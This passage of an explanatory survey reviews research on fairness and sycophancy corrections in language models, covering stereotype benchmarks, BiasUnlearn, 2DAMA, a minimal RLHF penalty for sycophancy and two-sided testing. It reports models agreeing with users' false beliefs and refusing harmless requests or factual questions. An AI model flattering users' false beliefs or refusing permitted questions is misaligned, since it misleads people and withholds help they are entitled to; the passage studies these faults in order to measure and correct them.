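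Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven models on seven kinds of task and concluded that alignment moves bias from explicit tasks to implicit ones. Their results support a weaker claim, that bias depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotypical option 15.6% of the time when judging which of two scenarios was more plausible. But GPT-5.4 mini chose it every time it was asked explicitly whom to put in charge, and 57.4% of the time when completing sentences, which is the reverse of the pattern they describe. They also tested no base models, so they can't show that alignment moved any bias.

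In the same study, the models refused 13.6% of fill-in-the-blank questions about race when the description was negative, but only 3.4% when it was positive. When they answered, they nearly always chose the stereotypical option, so a correction aimed at negative stereotypes can leave positive ones in place.

### When a model denies real differences

Training a model to treat groups equally can teach it that they never differ. Satyadev, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Equal Isn't Fair*, call this over-normalisation. In their example, a model was asked whether French or Albanian society is more comfortable expressing emotion and enjoying life, and it answered that the two don't differ much. The researchers count "France" as correct, based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for national cultures.

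They tested six models on pairs of countries with large differences in these scores.

| Model | Correct | Called the countries equal |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.7% | 0.1% |

Over-normalisation explains few of the errors. Qwen3 got 22.3% of the questions wrong but called the countries equal in only 0.1%, so it mostly failed in other ways, such as picking the wrong country. The study didn't compare models before and after a fairness correction. A national average is also a weak basis for a "correct" answer about a whole society, and developers may want models to avoid that kind of generalisation.

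Satyadev and colleagues propose DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer names a difference, but they report no results. If every pair rewards naming a difference, the model could learn to make differences up, much as Tülu 3 learned to deny true inventions after training on examples that contained only false ones.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for both mistakes. Each of its eight parts has 1,000 questions on which the model should distinguish between groups and 1,000 on which it shouldn't. For example, a synagogue hiring a director to plan its policies may legally restrict the search to Reform Jews, while most employers may not consider religion at all.

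Let A be the number of real differences that the model identifies correctly, N the number it should identify, and F the number of times it claims a difference where there is none. The two scores are

$$\text{difference awareness}=\frac{A}{N},\qquad\text{contextual awareness}=\frac{A}{A+F}$$

Suppose a model identifies 600 of 1,000 real differences and invents 200. It has found 60% of the real differences, and 75% of the differences it reports are real. After a correction, it identifies 300 and invents 50, which changes those figures to 30% and 86%. A larger share of the differences it reports are now real, but it misses most of the differences it should recognise.

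Wang and colleagues added four debiasing instructions to the prompts of three larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. The models date from 2024, and half of the test depends on contestable value judgments, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Still, the result shows how easily a fairness instruction can make factual answers worse. Most older tests wouldn't reveal this, because 32 of the 37 the researchers reviewed reward a model for ignoring group differences.

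### Stopping at neutral

BiasUnlearn, the method that brought Mistral 7B's stereotype score to 49.92, includes safeguards against overshooting. Liu and colleagues train a model in two ways at once. One pathway makes stereotypical sentences less likely, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

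averaged over the examples. This is essentially the DPO loss without a preferred answer. It falls as the stereotype y becomes less likely than it was in the original model. The other pathway uses ordinary imitation to make counter-stereotypical sentences more likely. A third term keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original's.

Both pathways push in the same direction, so the model would eventually pass neutral. Liu and colleagues slow this down by mixing a few counter-stereotypical sentences into the set the model is trained to forget. They also check the score for each type of bias during training. If the gender score falls below 50, for instance, they swap the two sets for gender only, so that training pushes that score back up.

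The table gives Llama 3 8B's scores, where 50 is neutral. BiasUnlearn trained the model on StereoSet sentences but not on CrowS-Pairs, so CrowS-Pairs is the better test of whether the correction carries over to new data.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | 75.3 | 54.7 |
| StereoSet, profession | 68.4 | 50.0 |
| StereoSet, race | 65.2 | 52.5 |
| StereoSet, religion | 64.7 | 50.0 |
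| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 60.3 | 49.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 59.1 | 50.3 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 74.3 | 52.4 |

The model's language ability score fell by only 0.4 points. In a separate test on GPT-2 Large, the full method ended at 53.7 after 1,000 steps. It ended at 44.7 without the counter-stereotypical sentences in the forgetting set, so including them helped prevent a reversal. Liu and colleagues removed each of the other parts of the method in turn but not the swapping, so it is unclear how much the swapping contributed.

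DPO on the same data kept lowering the score as training continued, so a developer would have had to stop training at the right moment. Balancing the pairs wouldn't solve this, since DPO on balanced data tends to leave an old preference in place.

A correction learned on one model can also be applied to another. When Liu and colleagues added the weight changes learned on the base model to Llama 3 8B Instruct, its stereotype score fell from 66.0 to 50.8. Developers might therefore not need to correct every version separately, but a faulty correction could spread in the same way.

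Liu and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, mainly on stereotype benchmarks and not on decisions such as hiring. A score of 50 also doesn't show that the model still uses gender when it should.

### Keeping gender where it is a fact

A model should give "he" and "she" similar probabilities after "The salesperson laughed because", but not after "The king laughed because". *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) presents 2DAMA, a method designed to remove gender bias in cases like the first while keeping the gender information in cases like the second.

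2DAMA runs a model on prompts about 219 stereotyped professions and 13 pairs such as king and queen, then uses the model's internal states to find which directions carry stereotypes and which carry factual gender. It edits the weights to erase the directions linked to stereotypes, but spares any whose link is below a chosen threshold.

To measure the result, the researchers took the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she" and fitted

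$$P(\text{he})-P(\text{she})=a_s x_s+a_f x_f+b$$

Here x_s and x_f are people's ratings of how strongly a word suggests a man, x_s through stereotype and x_f through fact. An ideal correction would bring a_s to zero and leave a_f unchanged. The table lists a_s, then a_f, for 2DAMA and for a version that doesn't try to preserve factual gender.

| Model | Original | Without sparing factual gender | 2DAMA |
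|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234, 0.311 | 0.118, 0.171 | 0.128, 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244, 0.322 | 0.098, 0.159 | 0.119, 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262, 0.333 | 0.084, 0.157 | 0.140, 0.209 |

In Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA halved the effect of stereotypes and cut the effect of factual gender by 36%. The simpler version cut these effects by 60% and 51%, respectively, so 2DAMA was more selective. In Llama 3 8B, 2DAMA looks weaker but no more selective, because the effect of factual gender was 1.5 times that of stereotypes under 2DAMA and 1.9 times under the simpler version.

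The stereotype and factual signals are hard to separate because many directions carry both. In the edited layers of Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA erased about 99% of the stereotype signal, but also 54% to 69% of the factual one. In these tests, both versions left some of the bias in place, and neither reversed it. The largest models in the study had 13 billion parameters.

### The smallest correction for sycophancy

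A correction for sycophancy needs a different target, because no rate of agreement is right for every conversation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, who traced sycophancy to the preferences of human raters, propose limiting the damage that RLHF does. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For each prompt x that contains a false belief, the trained model π must satisfy

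$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[A(x,y)]\le\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)}[A(x,y)]$$

In words, RLHF must not make the model agree with the false belief more often than it did before RLHF.

A model that contradicted everyone would meet this condition too. The researchers therefore choose, among all the models that meet it, the one closest to the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. They measure closeness by the KL divergence, KL(π ∥ π_RLHF). They prove that there is exactly one such model, and that RLHF produces it if each agreeing answer loses λ points of reward:

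$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{\text{average of }e^{kr}\text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{average of }e^{kr}\text{ over correcting answers}}\right)$$

Here r is the reward and k is the strength of training. In the earlier example, where k was 1, a one-point reward advantage for agreeing answers raised the rate of agreement from 20% to about 40%. The formula gives a one-point penalty, which brings the rate back to 20%. If corrections already score higher than agreeing answers, the penalty is zero and RLHF proceeds unchanged.

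The method avoids pushing further than necessary, but it leaves in place any sycophancy the model had before RLHF. It also requires a way to tell when the user's belief is false. Suppose a model agrees with a true belief 80% of the time, and the system misclassifies that belief as false. If agreement and disagreement otherwise earn the same reward, a one-point penalty lowers the rate to about 60%, so the model contradicts users who are right more often.

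Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also describe a single penalty that holds the average rate steady. A steady average can hide differences between prompts. Suppose the model initially agrees 20% of the time on two equally common kinds of prompt, and raters favour agreement by two points on the first kind and not at all on the second. With k at 1, a penalty of about 1.3 points keeps the average at 20%, but the rate rises to 34% on the first kind and falls to 6% on the second.

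Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia haven't tested their correction on a model. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who showed in 2024 that a similar penalty reduces sycophancy when a system picks the highest-scoring of several answers. That leaves open whether the smallest penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### Testing for the opposite fault

All these methods depend on a measure that can detect overshoot, which some can't. Xu and colleagues' score counts both neutral and counter-stereotypical answers as free of bias. One of their questions describes a jogger and a wheelchair user and asks who is productive, without giving any relevant information. A model that always chose the wheelchair user on such questions would score 100%.

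*Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested how accurately Llama 3 8B worked out whom a pronoun referred to. Without a correction, the model was right 98.1% of the time when the answer fitted a stereotype and 89.3% when it went against one. When the prompt included only counter-stereotypical examples, the bias reversed, with accuracies of 80.5% and 95.4%. With mostly counter-stereotypical examples, they were 95.4% and 96.6%. Testing only sentences whose answers went against a stereotype would have shown little difference between the two corrections and missed the reversal.

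In two-sided testing, developers pair every test of a fault with a test of the opposite fault, and stop the correction when either fault gets worse. For flattery, Ma and colleagues recommend checking that a model still accepts justified corrections, as do Shapira, Cheng and Orgad. In an invented example, a developer trains a model to resist empty objections and tests it every 100 steps, using 500 conversations for each figure.

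| Step | Correct answers dropped after an empty objection | Errors kept despite good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% |
| 100 | 28% | 19% |
| 200 | 18% | 21% |
| 300 | 12% | 34% |
| 400 | 9% | 52% |

A developer using only the first test would choose step 400, where the model ignores good evidence more than half the time. With both tests, the developer would stop at step 300 and go back to the checkpoint from step 200. The margin of error for a difference in the last column is about 5 points, so the 1-point rise by step 200 could be chance, but the 14-point rise by step 300 couldn't plausibly be. The developer should compare each checkpoint with step 0, not with the previous checkpoint, because a fault that grew by 3 points at a time would otherwise never trigger the rule.

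A developer might reasonably object that this rule is too strict. If nine in ten of these conversations involve empty objections, the overall error rate is 18.3% at step 200 and 14.2% at step 300, so stopping early causes more mistakes than it prevents. But a developer who relied on that average would also accept a model that ignores a third of justified corrections. The choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and measuring both at least lets developers see the tradeoff.

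Paired tests can also miss side effects. A correction for gender bias could leave the scores on both gender tests unchanged but worsen religious bias, which only a wider set of tests like Chand and colleagues' would catch. The developer also needs separate questions for the final evaluation, because scores used to choose a checkpoint overstate how well it performs.

Large developers report some results that measure both a fault and its opposite, mostly for refusals. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on both harmful and harmless requests, and found that they rarely refused the harmless ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, so its net score was slightly lower. Counting only refusals or only correct answers would have made this look like a clear improvement.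 These results are for finished models and don't show that Anthropic used the paired scores to decide when to stop a correction.
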